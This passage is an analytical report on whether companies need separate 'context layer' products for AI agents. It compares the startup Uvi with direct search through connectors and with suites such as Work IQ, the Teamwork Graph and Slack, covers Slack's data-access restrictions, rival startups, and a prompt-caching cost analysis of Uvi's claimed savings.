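Direct search will probably work poorly for vague questions. Stern might ask why Harrow is so cautious about new suppliers, but Harrow's messages may not contain those words. Li, Mao and colleagues found this problem when they asked agents which team member was reluctant to take on work. Some agents searched for words like "reluctant", found none and gave no answer, although one person had repeatedly declined tasks and missed deadlines.

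Defenders of direct search can reply that a good agent reads the conversations instead of relying on keywords. On 20 questions about people's behaviour, the two best agents scored 83%, while the human researchers scored 75%. An agent can also try other wordings, as the model did in Xue and colleagues' test. But that model may have known the public projects it was searching, and no model could guess that Harrow writes "PL" for Paylark. The agent has to come across the abbreviation first, so a context layer that had already matched the two names would have an advantage.

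Facts spread over many places are a more serious problem. Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, tested whether repeated searching makes a knowledge graph unnecessary. On questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, agents using a graph scored about 26 points higher on average than agents using an ordinary embedding index. The gap was two or three points on simpler questions. This is the best evidence in this report for Uvi's approach, although the comparison used whichever of five graph designs did best on each set of questions, which favors graphs.

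Defenders of direct search can answer that stronger models will close the gap. The test used small models from the Qwen2.5 family, far weaker than those companies use now. But the results only weakly support that answer, because the average gap across four sets of questions fell only from 7.8 points to 7.2 when the researchers moved from a model with 7 billion parameters to one with 32 billion.

Even strong agents can stop searching too early. Asked when two colleagues last met, some agents in the Slack test found a meeting in one channel, checked the messages around it and missed a later meeting in another channel. A store that listed every meeting by date would prevent this mistake. More reasoning may also help, since Opus 4.7 scored 48.8% overall on a low reasoning setting and 67.6% on a high one. Suresh and colleagues' loop also did badly when a question needed about seven documents,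 scoring 7.1%, but their measure makes the result look worse than it is. If a question needs seven documents, an agent that ranks a correct one first scores only 14%.

An agent can only search as well as its tools allow. Slack's message search returns a lot of surrounding data with each result, which fills the context window. Li, Mao and colleagues gave agents the whole workspace as exported files instead, and scores rose by an average of 7.85 percentage points. Most of the gain went to weaker models, with GPT-5.4-Mini gaining 16 points and Opus 5.5 only one, so this problem may be disappearing as models improve. Even so, the files cut the cost of running Opus 5.5 by about half. A company could export its own Slack messages in the same way, but the copy would go out of date and no longer follow Slack's access rights, so the company would lose two of the main advantages of direct search.

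Searching exported files also works less well as the collection grows. When Li, Zhang and colleagues doubled their collection from 100,000 to 200,000 documents by adding irrelevant ones, the grep agent needed 87 tool calls per question instead of 39, and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. Level Agency's store holds almost that many items, though most are Slack messages and much shorter than the web documents in the test. Slack and Jira have their own search indexes, so an agent that uses their connectors wouldn't have to scan every message. A large company that searches its tools directly still depends on prepared indexes, but the tools' suppliers maintain them.

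Connectors are worth having, but they become hard to manage when there are many. In the simulated software company of *TheMCPCompany* (2025), agents did better with connectors than with a web browser. But *LiveMCPBench* (2025) tested 12 models on 95 everyday tasks and identified finding the right tool as the main bottleneck. PayPal addresses this with a search engine for its connectors, which placed a suitable tool among the first five results for 43 of 45 requests, according to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026). For a request to send a Slack message, it found the equivalent tool for Microsoft Teams, which PayPal uses instead. This fix takes fairly little work because a company has far fewer tools than messages.

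### Notes and memory

Direct search also repeats work, because every agent asked about Paylark has to find the same thread. Xue and colleagues point out that an index is more efficient for code that people search often. A company can avoid some of the repetition by writing the answers down, without buying a context layer.

The simplest way is a plain text file that the agent reads at the start of each session. Claude Code looks for a file with the name CLAUDE.md, and Codex for one with the name AGENTS.md. Harrow's file could include these lines:

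> "PL" means Paylark. We stopped using it in March 2026 because it held test refunds for nine days. See #payments, 3 March.

With these lines, Stern's agent could have skipped most of its search. Any employee can read the file, correct it and see who changed it. But someone has to write it, and every line takes up space in the context window whether or not it matters to the task. A file like this works better for a few dozen lasting facts, such as abbreviations and rules for testing code, than for thousands of separate decisions.

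An agent can also write its own notes. When it finishes Stern's task, it saves what it learned about Paylark in a file, and it reads or searches its saved files at the start of later sessions. The coding assistants at SAP keep notes like these. People don't have to write these notes, but an agent can save a mistake as easily as a fact, and most of what it saves may be useless, as in the audit that Dadhich cites. The notes also tend to stay with one employee's agent, so they may not help a colleague who asks about Paylark the next day.

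Another option is to keep records of past sessions and search them when needed. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested this at the consulting firm PwC with 116 questions about long chat histories. They compared grep with embedding search in ten combinations of model and software, and grep scored higher in all ten when the results appeared directly in the conversation. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 in PwC's own software scored 93.1% with grep and 83.6% with embeddings.

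Grep's lead was fragile, however. When the software saved the results to a file that the agent had to open, embeddings won in five of the ten combinations, and GPT-5.4's score with grep in Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2%. In a second experiment on the same full histories, Opus 4.6 in PwC's software scored 92.2% with embeddings and 89.7% with grep. That software also gave every agent 15 passages from an embedding search before it began, even in the grep tests. These results don't justify choosing one search method over the other, but they suggest that a strong model can answer most questions about past sessions with either, at least when someone has already extracted the dates and events from the chats, as PwC had.

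Notes become more useful when agents share them, but sharing brings back much of the work that direct search was supposed to avoid. If every agent at Harrow can read the note about Paylark, someone has to merge it with similar notes, mark it as out of date if Paylark speeds up its refunds, and hide it from people who can't open #payments. A context layer requires the same work for everything the company writes, while shared notes require it only for answers that someone has already asked for.

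## The case for relying on software suites and AI developers

Harrow already pays Atlassian for Jira and Confluence, Salesforce for Slack, and an AI developer for the model behind its coding agent. If one of these suppliers can tell the agent why Harrow dropped Paylark, Harrow has little need for a contract with a startup. Several large suppliers opened the records they hold to outside agents in 2026. Company context may become an ordinary feature of software that companies already have, as search did.

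### Microsoft, Atlassian and Slack

A software suite is a family of workplace programs from one supplier, with shared accounts and storage. Microsoft has built a context layer called Work IQ for its suite, Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook, Teams and Word. Microsoft's *Announcing the new Work IQ APIs* describes a system that continuously reads email, calendars, meetings, chats, files and a company's other business systems, indexes them by meaning, and keeps a model of who works with whom. Work IQ also supports Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Microsoft set 16 June 2026 as the date for Work IQ's full release to other agents through application programming interfaces (APIs), which define the requests one program accepts from another.

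An agent can get company context from Work IQ by sending a question to the Chat service, which returns the answer, with citations, that Copilot would have given an employee. It can also request the material behind such an answer from the Context service and do its own reasoning. A company that wants to choose its own model will probably prefer Context, because Chat returns Copilot's answer whichever model the agent runs on. Work IQ also offers ten general tools for actions such as sending email, and storage for an agent's unfinished work during a long task.

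Atlassian's context layer is the Teamwork Graph, which links people, projects, documents and decisions in Atlassian's products and in other companies' tools. It held more than 150 billion connections when Atlassian opened it to outside agents on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian opens Teamwork Graph and pushes Rovo into agentic execution* (2026). Agents can write to the graph as well as read it. If an agent at Harrow worked out that ticket PAY-212 carried out the decision in the Slack thread, it could save that link for the next agent, though it could just as easily save a wrong one.

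Outside agents already make heavy use of Atlassian's records. Atlassian reports more than five million tool calls a day through its server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that agents use to make requests. At ten calls per task, that would be about half a million tasks a day. Nearly a third of the calls make changes, such as updating a ticket, and 44% of users are not on software teams. Stanciuc reports no usage figure for Uvi.

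Atlassian's customers can choose, for each outside tool, whether to index its material in advance or retrieve it live without storing it, so the choice between a context layer and direct search becomes a setting. Companies with unusual software can build their own connectors, as Mercedes-Benz did for the systems in which it tracks defects, requirements and software releases. Atlassian credits this work with making software delivery ten times faster, but it does not say how it measured this, and connectors alone seem unlikely to have produced such a gain.

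Slack offers agents search instead of a graph. On 17 February 2026, it released two ways for agents to query a company's messages, a Model Context Protocol server and a Real-Time Search API. Slack (2026) named more than 50 partners building on them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An agent searches on behalf of a particular employee and receives only the messages and files that employee can open. It can then fetch the whole thread around a result.

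The quality of this search depends on the company's Slack plan and the agent's phrasing. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* explains that a request phrased as a question can trigger a search by meaning, but only on the more expensive plans. Other requests get a keyword search, which matches "plan" with "planning" but not with synonyms. Harrow's agent would therefore do better to ask "Why did we stop using Paylark?" than to send "Paylark refunds", since the thread it needs uses only the abbreviation "PL". Even a successful search returns only messages, so the agent still has to work out what Levi and Haddad decided.

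### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

AI developers hold fewer of the original records, apart from Google, which owns Gmail, Google Docs and Google Drive. They rely heavily on connecting their agents to the suites. For example, Atlassian's server works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the Claude app in Slack can search a company's channels, messages and files. An employee can also mention Claude in a Slack thread to give it a task there.

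The suites and the AI developers are both partners and rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an AI teammate that works inside Slack. Some Salesforce employees worried that it competed directly with their own company's agents, Slackbot and Agentforce (Constantin, 2026, *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor*). Two months later Slack launched Slack Code, which puts coding agents from Anthropic, GitHub and others into shared channels.

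Slack Code could affect Uvi in particular. Nuñez (2026) points out in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* that most work with coding agents takes place between one person and one agent, where colleagues can't see it. That makes coding sessions a valuable source for a context layer, and Uvi is unusual in listing them as one. If teams move those sessions into Slack channels, colleagues can read them and any agent connected to Slack can search them. Slack Code is available on every Slack plan, but customers need their own access to the agents.

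The AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun to offer professional services and "forward-deployed" engineers, who adapt the developer's products to a particular company's systems. Jedify, a rival of Uvi, sees these services as a threat, according to SiliconANGLE's *Jedify raises $24M to give enterprise AI agents the business context* (2026). An engineer who spends three months with Harrow's payments team can learn that "PL" means Paylark by asking someone. Such help is expensive, however, and more likely to suit a bank with 50,000 employees than an online shop.

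### What a company gains from its existing suppliers

A suite holds the original records and their access rights. When Levi edits a Confluence page, Atlassian doesn't have to wait for a connector to pass on the change. When an employee leaves a private group in Teams, Microsoft already has the new membership list. According to Microsoft's *Work IQ* (2026), every request runs as a specific user and reaches only what that user may see, and administrators can add rules, such as one that stops agents from sending sensitive data outside the company. An independent store has to copy all these permissions from each tool and keep the copies current.

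Existing contracts are a less technical advantage, but probably a larger one for many buyers. A company that keeps its email with Microsoft already trusts Microsoft with it. A startup that wants to read the same email has to pass a security review, agree on terms for handling the data, and convince the buyer that it will still exist in three years.

Suites can also include company context in the price of something else. A Copilot licence covers the use of Work IQ inside Copilot, so a company that already has licences pays nothing extra for it. The company still pays by usage when its own agents or another supplier's agents draw on Work IQ, so a company that prefers Claude or ChatGPT saves much less. Even so, a startup has to persuade customers to pay separately for something many will see as already included.

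Harrow's records show the weakness of each suite. Atlassian holds the January plan and ticket PAY-212, and could link the ticket to the commit by the ticket number. It would then have a full record of what happened to Paylark except for the nine-day refunds, which Levi mentioned only in Slack. Slack holds that reason but not the ticket or the plan.

### monday.com as a customer of both

A company can use a suite, an AI developer and an independent context layer together. More than 250,000 companies plan and track their work on monday.com. In May 2025 monday.com spent a month adding AI features, but they didn't lead to sustained use. It then rebuilt the product around agents, with Claude at its core, according to *How monday.com transformed its platform into an agent-first product* (Todorova, 2026), which Anthropic published. The new version came out in May 2026, and by August customers had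 interacted with its agents more than five million times.

Each agent on monday.com's rebuilt platform has a name, a picture and its own access permissions, and colleagues assign it work much as they would to each other. The agents use the boards, workflows and project history that monday.com already holds. One type turns decisions into tracked tasks. Customers can also connect an agent that Anthropic hosts, have it write code in their own computing environment, and get the result back on the original ticket. Because monday.com supplies the context for Anthropic's model, customers don't need a separate context store.

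Yet monday.com is also one of the three users Uvi names. The most likely explanation is that the two products cover different records. The rebuild is for the boards of monday.com's customers, whereas Uvi reads Slack, code and coding sessions, where monday.com's own engineers presumably discuss how their software should work. If so, even a company that sells agents with built-in context sees a gap its own platform doesn't fill. But a company in the middle of such a rebuild has good reason to try many AI tools, so it may only be trying Uvi out.

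### Slack's limits on outside companies

Independent companies can only supply records that the owners of each tool let them read, and that permission can change quickly, as Glean discovered. Glean, founded by former Google employees, is the best established of the independents discussed here. Computerworld's *Salesforce changes Slack API terms to block bulk data access for LLMs* describes how its software gathers material from about 100 workplace platforms, which included Slack, and lets employees search it in one place.

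On 29 May 2025 Slack published new terms for its APIs, which took effect immediately for new apps and on 30 June for existing ones. Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) presents them as clarifications that reinforce existing safeguards. For Glean they were much more than that. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) explains that the terms prohibit:

- exporting Slack data in bulk;
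- keeping permanent copies, archives or indexes of it;
- using it in large language models.

Glean told its customers that it could now reach Slack only one query at a time, so their results would depend on Slack's own search. McLaughlin and Palazzolo report in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that the limit applied even when a customer consented to the access.

Slack also lowered the rate at which apps from outside its official marketplace could read message histories. It said this would help protect against unvetted apps extracting data in bulk. That concern is reasonable, because a second copy of every message in a company is an attractive target for thieves. But it doesn't explain the ban on storage as well, because the ban also covers apps that have passed Slack's review. Salesforce sells its own AI products, and keeping rivals from building an index of Slack helps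 it sell them.

The ban on storage still applies in 2026, although agents can search Slack more easily than when the ban began. Under Slack's documentation for the Real-Time Search API, developers "must not store or copy" anything they retrieve through it. They also may not train on the data or scrape a workspace for purposes unrelated to a user's query.

Companies that write software for themselves have more freedom. When Slack (2025) revised the terms again in October, it stressed that the section on distributed apps had only ever covered third-party apps, not a customer's internal ones. It also added language on temporary caching, or short-term storage that speeds up a program. Level Agency's store of Slack messages is therefore probably allowed if Slack counts it as Level's own app and the messages didn't come through the Real-Time Search API. The same store might not be allowed if it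 were sold as a product to other companies.

#### What this means for Uvi

Uvi sells to several companies, so it would normally count as a third party. Slack is the first source on its list. Suppose Uvi stores Decision 41, the record that Harrow dropped Paylark because of slow refunds. The record paraphrases three Slack messages and links to the thread. Slack could fairly argue that a permanent collection of such records is an index or a long-term data store, even if it contains no verbatim messages.

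Uvi could get around this problem by storing what it learns from Jira and code and searching Slack live for the rest, or by having each customer run the software as an internal app. It may also have a private agreement with Salesforce. Stanciuc doesn't report which of these, if any, Uvi uses. Live search would comply with the terms but lose some of the benefit of preparing answers in advance, particularly for reasons that people mention only in chat.

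Other companies already combine stored knowledge with live search. Guru, which Slack lists among its partners, adds live Slack results to a store of company knowledge that people have verified. Nalvin, another partner, uses the Real-Time Search API to connect conversations to tickets, documents and customer feedback so that product teams keep the context. Slack advertises this service, which is very close to what Uvi offers.

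#### Fees and blocks elsewhere

SAP has been stricter than Slack. In April 2026 it barred outside agents from calling its APIs directly and told customers to use its own assistant, Joule, according to *企业AI智能体管理分裂* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. A security update in June blocked workarounds, and SAP began to charge for each call through its integration software. SAP can do this because its customers' financial and supply-chain records are extremely hard to move. But in February a German-speaking user group had found that only 3% of customers used SAP's own AI in regular work, though SAP disputed the sample size. If the figure is roughly right, SAP is forcing customers towards an assistant that few of them had chosen to use.

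Salesforce lets outside agents use its main customer-records product but wants to charge for access. It opened the product's functions to them in April 2026. The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that by October Salesforce was planning to make companies register those agents, a step towards charging for each use. LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) reports that under Salesforce's pricing model, the more autonomous kind of agent will use up paid credits whenever it calls the company's Model Context Protocol server.

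Fees per call would favor a store over direct search. An agent that makes 12 calls to answer a question incurs 12 fees, and incurs them again when another employee asks the same question the next day. A context layer that has already read the records can answer both times without another call. Such fees help companies like Uvi wherever the tool's owner allows storage. If Salesforce extended the fees to Slack and kept its ban on storage, independent companies would have to pay for every question and couldn't keep the answers.

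### The independents' reply

Independent companies argue first that no suite covers everything. This argument has weakened since the suites began to connect to each other. Atlassian has more than 50 connectors, including ones for Google Drive, GitHub and Microsoft Teams. It illustrates its graph with a Slack thread in which three engineers agree to change an API. The graph links the thread to the code that made the change and the Jira ticket that records it. Stanciuc gives almost exactly the same example for Uvi.

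However, Salesforce owns Slack, and unless Atlassian has a separate agreement with Salesforce, the ban on storage applies to it as it does to Glean, so Atlassian would have to search Slack live. Microsoft would face the same obstacle. Each suite fully controls only its own records, and competing suppliers have little incentive to share theirs on generous terms. An independent supplier has the same difficulty with every tool, but it has no product of its own to favour.

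Jedify also argues that AI developers have a conflict of interest when companies give them their data, because they sell tokens and earn more when agents read more. An independent layer would avoid this conflict and let companies change models freely. The point about incentives is sound, though competition between developers limits how many tokens they can waste. The point about changing models doesn't count against Work IQ or the Teamwork Graph, which serve other companies' agents too. Jedify's independence is limited, since the database company Snowflake is among its investors and the two are integrating their products.

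The independents' best argument is that the reasons for a decision are often spread across several products. The venture firm Foundation Capital made a general case for this in a December 2025 essay on "context graphs", its name for linked records of how and why a company made its decisions. The firm's partners Jaya Gupta and Ashu Garg argued that established business software mostly stores the current state of things, such as a customer's discount, and loses the exceptions, approvals and precedents behind it. In their view, startups whose agents carry out the work could record this reasoning as it happens and become the next generation of large software companies. Foundation Capital invests in such startups, so it benefits if other investors and customers agree.

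The essay supports Uvi less than it may seem to, because its argument favours software that takes part in a decision and can record the reasoning as it happens. Most of Uvi's sources are records that people have already written, so Uvi can't recover a reason that nobody typed into Slack or mentioned in a meeting. Coding sessions are a partial exception, because an engineer often explains a change to the agent while making it.

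The claim that established software keeps only the current state is also truer of sales software than of engineering software. Jira records changes to a ticket, and code repositories keep earlier versions of the code and record who changed it. At Harrow, these histories would show when Levi removed Paylark but not why. Atlassian can therefore answer the essay by connecting the histories it already has to conversations elsewhere, which it is trying to do with its graph. Somebody could test whether Atlassian or Uvi finds the reason more often by trying both on a list of one company's past decisions and having the people who made them judge the answers.

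### Uvi's rivals and their investors

At least four other startups raised money in 2026 to supply company context to AI agents. The table includes Uvi for comparison. A pre-seed round comes before a seed round, and a Series A normally follows the seed round once a company has some customers.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Amount | Lead investor | Data covered | Stated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
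| Qontext | February | $2.7 million, pre-seed | HV Capital | Information on customers, products, processes and policies | One store that many AI tools can reuse |
| Jedify | 10 June | $24 million, Series A | Norwest | Business databases, documents, Slack threads and meeting recordings | Joins business figures to written material, independently of AI developers |
| Euno | 9 September | $23 million, Series A | N47 | Information on how a company builds, uses and governs its data | Works out which data an agent should trust and may use |
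| Uvi | 14 October | $7.5 million, seed | CT Innovations and Cardumen | Chat, tickets, documents, code, coding sessions and meeting notes | Explains what a company decided and why |
| Modus | Month not given | $10 million, seed | Insight Partners | Analysts' queries, dashboards, documents, code and conversations | Learns from daily use instead of hand-written definitions |

Most of these companies start with a different problem from Uvi's. Jedify, Euno and Modus focus mainly on business figures. The Next Web's *Euno raises $23m to give enterprise AI agents the context they lack* explains that a large company may have several versions of its customer churn, the rate at which customers leave, and that an agent with access to the database can't tell which one the finance team trusts. Euno tries to infer the trusted version from patterns in how the company uses its data. According to CTech's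 *Wiz, Cyera and Eon founders back Israeli AI startup Euno*, it then refines its picture using feedback from the agents.

Modus is more similar to Uvi. It studies the queries analysts run repeatedly and the dashboards teams rely on, and it also reads source code and the internal conversations in which people make business decisions, according to CTech's *Former Cyera and Lusha executives launch Modus with $10 million Seed round*. Like Uvi, it works with any model, and it claims to cut token use by up to ten times. Qontext focuses on marketing, sales and customer support, according to Tech.eu's *Qontext closes $2.7M pre-seed round to develop a context layer for AI*.

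Uvi is the only one of the five whose published list includes both tickets and coding sessions, so it differs most clearly in its focus on how engineers make and carry out decisions. That focus gives Uvi a well-defined first group of customers, but it also means competing more directly with Atlassian, whose software already holds the tickets. The startups that deal with business figures also face large rivals in Databricks and Snowflake, which store much of that data and are making it easier for agents to use.

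Together the five rounds come to about $67 million, of which Jedify and Euno raised 70%. Investors evidently believe that companies will pay for context separately from their models. But their opinions are not fully independent. Yotam Segev, a co-founder of the data-security company Cyera, invested in Euno. Cyera's founders also backed Modus, whose technology chief used to work at Cyera. Emil Eifrem of the database company Neo4j invested in Qontext. Several of these people know the problem well, and some also sell products that would benefit if context layers became common.

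The rounds are much weaker evidence of customer demand. Euno names two customers, the market-research company AlphaSense and the telecoms company Zayo, and says it works with Fortune 500 companies, but it hasn't disclosed its revenue or number of customers. A partner at N47 called Euno the only company building this kind of infrastructure specifically for AI, which is hard to reconcile with the other four. Venture investors also expect many of their investments to fail, so they can reasonably invest before anyone knows whether a market exists.

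Euno's next round may be more informative. Its chief executive, Sarah Levy, said that the company might raise money again within 12 months if customers continued to take up the product (Metinko, 2026, *AI context platform Euno raises $23 million*). Renewals would be even better evidence, particularly from companies that already had Work IQ or the Teamwork Graph and kept paying a startup as well.

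## How far Uvi's cost and speed figures can be trusted

Uvi compared its software with agents that companies build themselves from a model and connectors, using the same model for both. According to Stanciuc, Uvi estimated that an answer cost $0.10 to $0.16 with its software and $0.75 to $1.41 with the company-built agents, and that the company-built agents took more than twice as long to respond.

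Uvi puts the cost gap at about eight times, which is roughly right if both cost ranges run from easy questions to hard ones. Dividing the lower ends of the ranges gives 7.5, and dividing the upper ends gives 8.8. But Stanciuc doesn't report what the ranges cover. If they reflect something else, such as differences between the agents, the gap could be as small as 4.7 times ($0.75 against $0.16) or as large as 14.1 ($1.41 against $0.10).

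### Why repeated searching is expensive

A language model retains nothing between requests, so each time an agent searches, its software resends the whole conversation with the new result at the end. The model therefore processes the first search result again at every later step.

Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of P tokens, containing its instructions, its tool descriptions and the question. It makes k searches, and each adds r tokens. The agent calls the model k + 1 times, once before each search and once to write the answer, so the model reads this much in total:

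total input = (k + 1)P + rk(k + 1)/2

The first part is the starting prompt, which the model reads on every call. The second part is the search results. The model reads the first result k times, the second k − 1 times, and so on down to once for the last.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose P is 5,000 and r is 4,000. An agent that makes ten searches reads 275,000 tokens, about 20 times the 14,000 read by an agent that makes only one search because a context layer has already connected the records.

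AI developers reduce this cost with prompt caching. They keep the processed form of a prompt for a short time, often five minutes, and charge less if the next request begins with the same text. In the ten-search example, only 45,000 of the 275,000 tokens are new. If the other 230,000 cost a tenth of the normal price, the bill equals that for 68,000 full-price tokens. The one-search bill falls to the equivalent of 9,500 tokens, so the ten-search bill is about 7 times as large, down from about 20.

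Actual discounts vary by model. Anthropic charges 25% extra for text that the cache stores for five minutes, then 10% of the normal price to reread it on most models and 5% on Claude Opus 5.5, according to its *Pricing*. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million to reread, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens, $12.50 per million to store text and $1 per million to reread it. The table applies these prices to the example, assuming that the cache stores all new text and that Fable 5.2 carries the usual 25% surcharge.

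| Model | Ten searches, no caching | One search, no caching | Ten searches, cached | One search, cached | Ratio, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.55 | $0.03 | $0.16 | $0.02 | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.10 | $0.06 | $0.27 | $0.05 | 5.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.20 | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.09 | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $2.75 | $0.14 | $0.79 | $0.12 | 6.7 |

These amounts cover only what the model reads. What it writes costs more per token, but there is much less of it.

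A gap of the size Uvi reports is therefore believable. With caching, GPT-6 Astra falls within both of Uvi's ranges, though this is partly luck because the inputs are invented. The table also suggests Uvi's own answers are not especially cheap. Ten cents buys 50,000 uncached input tokens on Sonnet 5.5, hundreds of times the length of the short passage in the Harrow example. Either Uvi tested an expensive model or its software reads much more than a short passage for each answer.

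### What the test leaves out

Stanciuc's article doesn't name the model or describe the questions. The questions matter because a context layer does best when it has already worked out the answer. If Uvi asked why a company made old decisions, its software may have needed only one lookup per question. Questions about a message from this morning, or ones that require reading the code closely, would probably narrow the gap in cost and speed.

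The article doesn't give the accuracy of the answers either. Suppose a wrong answer wastes ten minutes of an engineer's time, worth about $10. At the midpoints of its ranges, Uvi saves $0.95 an answer. If its answers were wrong 10 percentage points more often than the company-built agents' answers, the extra mistakes would cost more than the saving.

#### How well the rival agents worked

Uvi hasn't disclosed who built the rival agents or how good they were. A badly built agent can waste a lot of money without anyone noticing, and caching is easy to get wrong. The cache works only if a new request matches the stored text exactly from the first token. PrivateGPT, an open-source program for asking questions about private documents, put the current time, down to fractions of a second, at the start of the model's instructions. Every request then began differently, so the cache never matched.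 Its developers fixed this by giving the model only the date.

*Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines 120 caching faults that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In 108 cases the fault caused no error, so the agent kept giving normal answers at a higher price. One such fault raised costs by about 75%. If popular projects with thousands of contributors have had these faults, an agent built for a comparison could easily have one too.

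Caching saves a lot of money when it works. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran research agents at PwC on four models, with 40 sessions for each model and cache setting. Caching cut the cost by 41% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and by about 80% with GPT-5.2. Each agent searched the web repeatedly and had 10,000 tokens of unchanging instructions, which suit caching well. An agent with shorter instructions and longer search results might save less.

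Readers can't tell from Uvi's eightfold gap whether caching worked in its test. With the same invented inputs as before, six searches cost 8.5 times as much as one without caching and four times as much with it. A company that found and fixed broken caching would cut its agent's costs by about two-thirds without buying anything.

#### Bulky search results

An agent can also waste tokens by reading more of each result than it needs. In November 2025 Anthropic described how an agent can avoid this by writing a short program that calls the connectors and passes only the useful part of the results to the model. In Anthropic's example, an agent copies the transcript of a sales meeting from Google Drive to Salesforce. Ordinarily the whole transcript goes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A program can copy it without the model reading any of it. The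 agent can also open the descriptions of only the tools it needs, instead of loading every connected tool's description at the start. Anthropic says this reduces token use by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000, but only an agent with a great many tools would save that much.

Alper tested the method for the research site AIMultiple and found a smaller but still large saving. The average task needed 3,310 input tokens instead of 15,417, and the agent completed every task either way. With the method, the agent wrote more than twice as much, because programs are longer than simple requests, and took 7% longer. At Opus 5.5 prices, the cost of a task would fall from about 6.3 cents to 1.7 cents.

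The method helps less when the model has to read the text to judge it. A program can remove the extra data that Slack returns with each message, but it can't identify a complaint about refunds as the reason Harrow dropped Paylark. To run programs safely, the company also has to isolate them from its other systems and monitor them.

Judging by Uvi's speed figure, bulky search results may explain part of the cost gap. An agent that makes ten searches calls the model 11 times, while an agent that makes one search calls it twice, so the first should take around five times as long. Uvi reports only "more than twice". Four searches that each returned 15,000 tokens would fit both of Uvi's figures better. With caching, they would cost eight times as much as one 4,000-token search and need two and a half times as many model calls. If a program trimmed each of those results to 4,000 tokens, they would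 cost only 2.7 times as much. This is guesswork, because Uvi hasn't published the details of its test, but it shows how much the result could depend on the quality of the rival agents.

### What others have measured

Independent tests mostly find smaller gaps than Uvi's, though none compares the same two things Uvi did. Suresh and colleagues at Microsoft found that their search loop used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search on web pages. On company financial filings, which averaged about 140 pages, the loop used 7.8 times as many, or 114,800 tokens per question. That ratio is close to Uvi's, but it measures tokens rather than dollars, and caching would make the dollar gap smaller. The single search was also far less accurate than the loop.

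*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent to a fixed sequence of steps that rewrote each question, searched once and re-ranked the results. The agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens, and took 1.5 times as long. It could only search or answer, and in one test it searched again in only 10% of cases, so these figures probably understate the cost of a more persistent agent. The fixed sequence also had no store of decisions, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much preparing one would help.

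At Level Agency, the marketing firm with a knowledge graph, Claude used nearly four times as many tokens with ordinary connectors as with the graph. This comparison is the most similar to Uvi's because both setups searched one company's real records.

| Comparison | Tokens or cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Company-built agents against Uvi, from Uvi's test | About 8 times the cost | More than 2 times |
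| Search loop against one search, web pages (Suresh and colleagues) | 2.6 times the tokens | Not given |
| Search loop against one search, financial filings (Suresh and colleagues) | 7.8 times the tokens | Not given |
| Agent against fixed sequence (Ferrazzi and colleagues) | 3.3 times the input, 1.9 times the output | 1.5 times |
| Ordinary connectors against a graph, Level Agency | Nearly 4 times the tokens | Not given |
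| Ordinary connector calls against programs (Alper) | 4.4 times the tokens | 0.93 times |

Modus's claim to cut token use by up to ten times is weaker than Uvi's. "Up to" describes only the best case, and Modus has published no test. It also did not name its customers when it announced its funding, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli AI startup Modus emerges from stealth with $10 million*. Uvi could claim "up to 14 times" if it also reported only its best case. The two startups have similar products and report similar savings, but this adds little evidence because both have the same reason to compare themselves with a wasteful agent.

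Uvi's advantage over a reasonably built agent seems more likely to be three or four times than eight, although a company with long documents and a poorly built agent could well see eight.

### When the saving would cover Uvi's fee

Stanciuc doesn't report whether the $0.10 to $0.16 includes any of Uvi's fee. If it covers only the model's bill, a customer has to subtract the fee from the saving. At a saving of $0.95 an answer, a customer would need about 10,500 answers a month to recover an assumed monthly fee of $10,000. Uvi's ranges allow a saving as low as $0.59, which would require about 17,000 answers, or as high as $1.31, which would require about 7,600.

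The price of a similar product gives some idea of whether $10,000 is realistic. Unblocked sells a context layer for coding agents that draws on code, chat, tickets and documents. Its plans start at $19 per user a month, according to Unblocked's *Information for AI Models and Crawlers*. At that price, $10,000 covers about 526 people, and each needs 20 answers a month, or about one per working day, for the saving to cover the fee. A software engineer whose agent looks things up while it works would easily reach that, but someone in sales who asks two questions a week would not.

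But this calculation assumes that Uvi's rival agents are unchanged. With Opus 5.5 and caching, the hypothetical ten-search agent costs only about $0.23 more per answer than the one-search agent. Each user would then need about 84 answers a month, or four per working day. Engineers could still reach that number, but no longer easily.

Falling prices would also raise the break-even point. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the input price of its GPT-5.6 Terra model by 20% and that of its smaller GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, according to a post on its developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*. If the model in Uvi's test became 80% cheaper, company-built agents would still cost eight times as much as Uvi, but the saving per answer would shrink from $0.95 to $0.19. Each user would then need 100 answers to offset a $19 fee. A customer on a long contract with a fixed fee would bear the risk of such price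 cuts.

#### The cost of building the store

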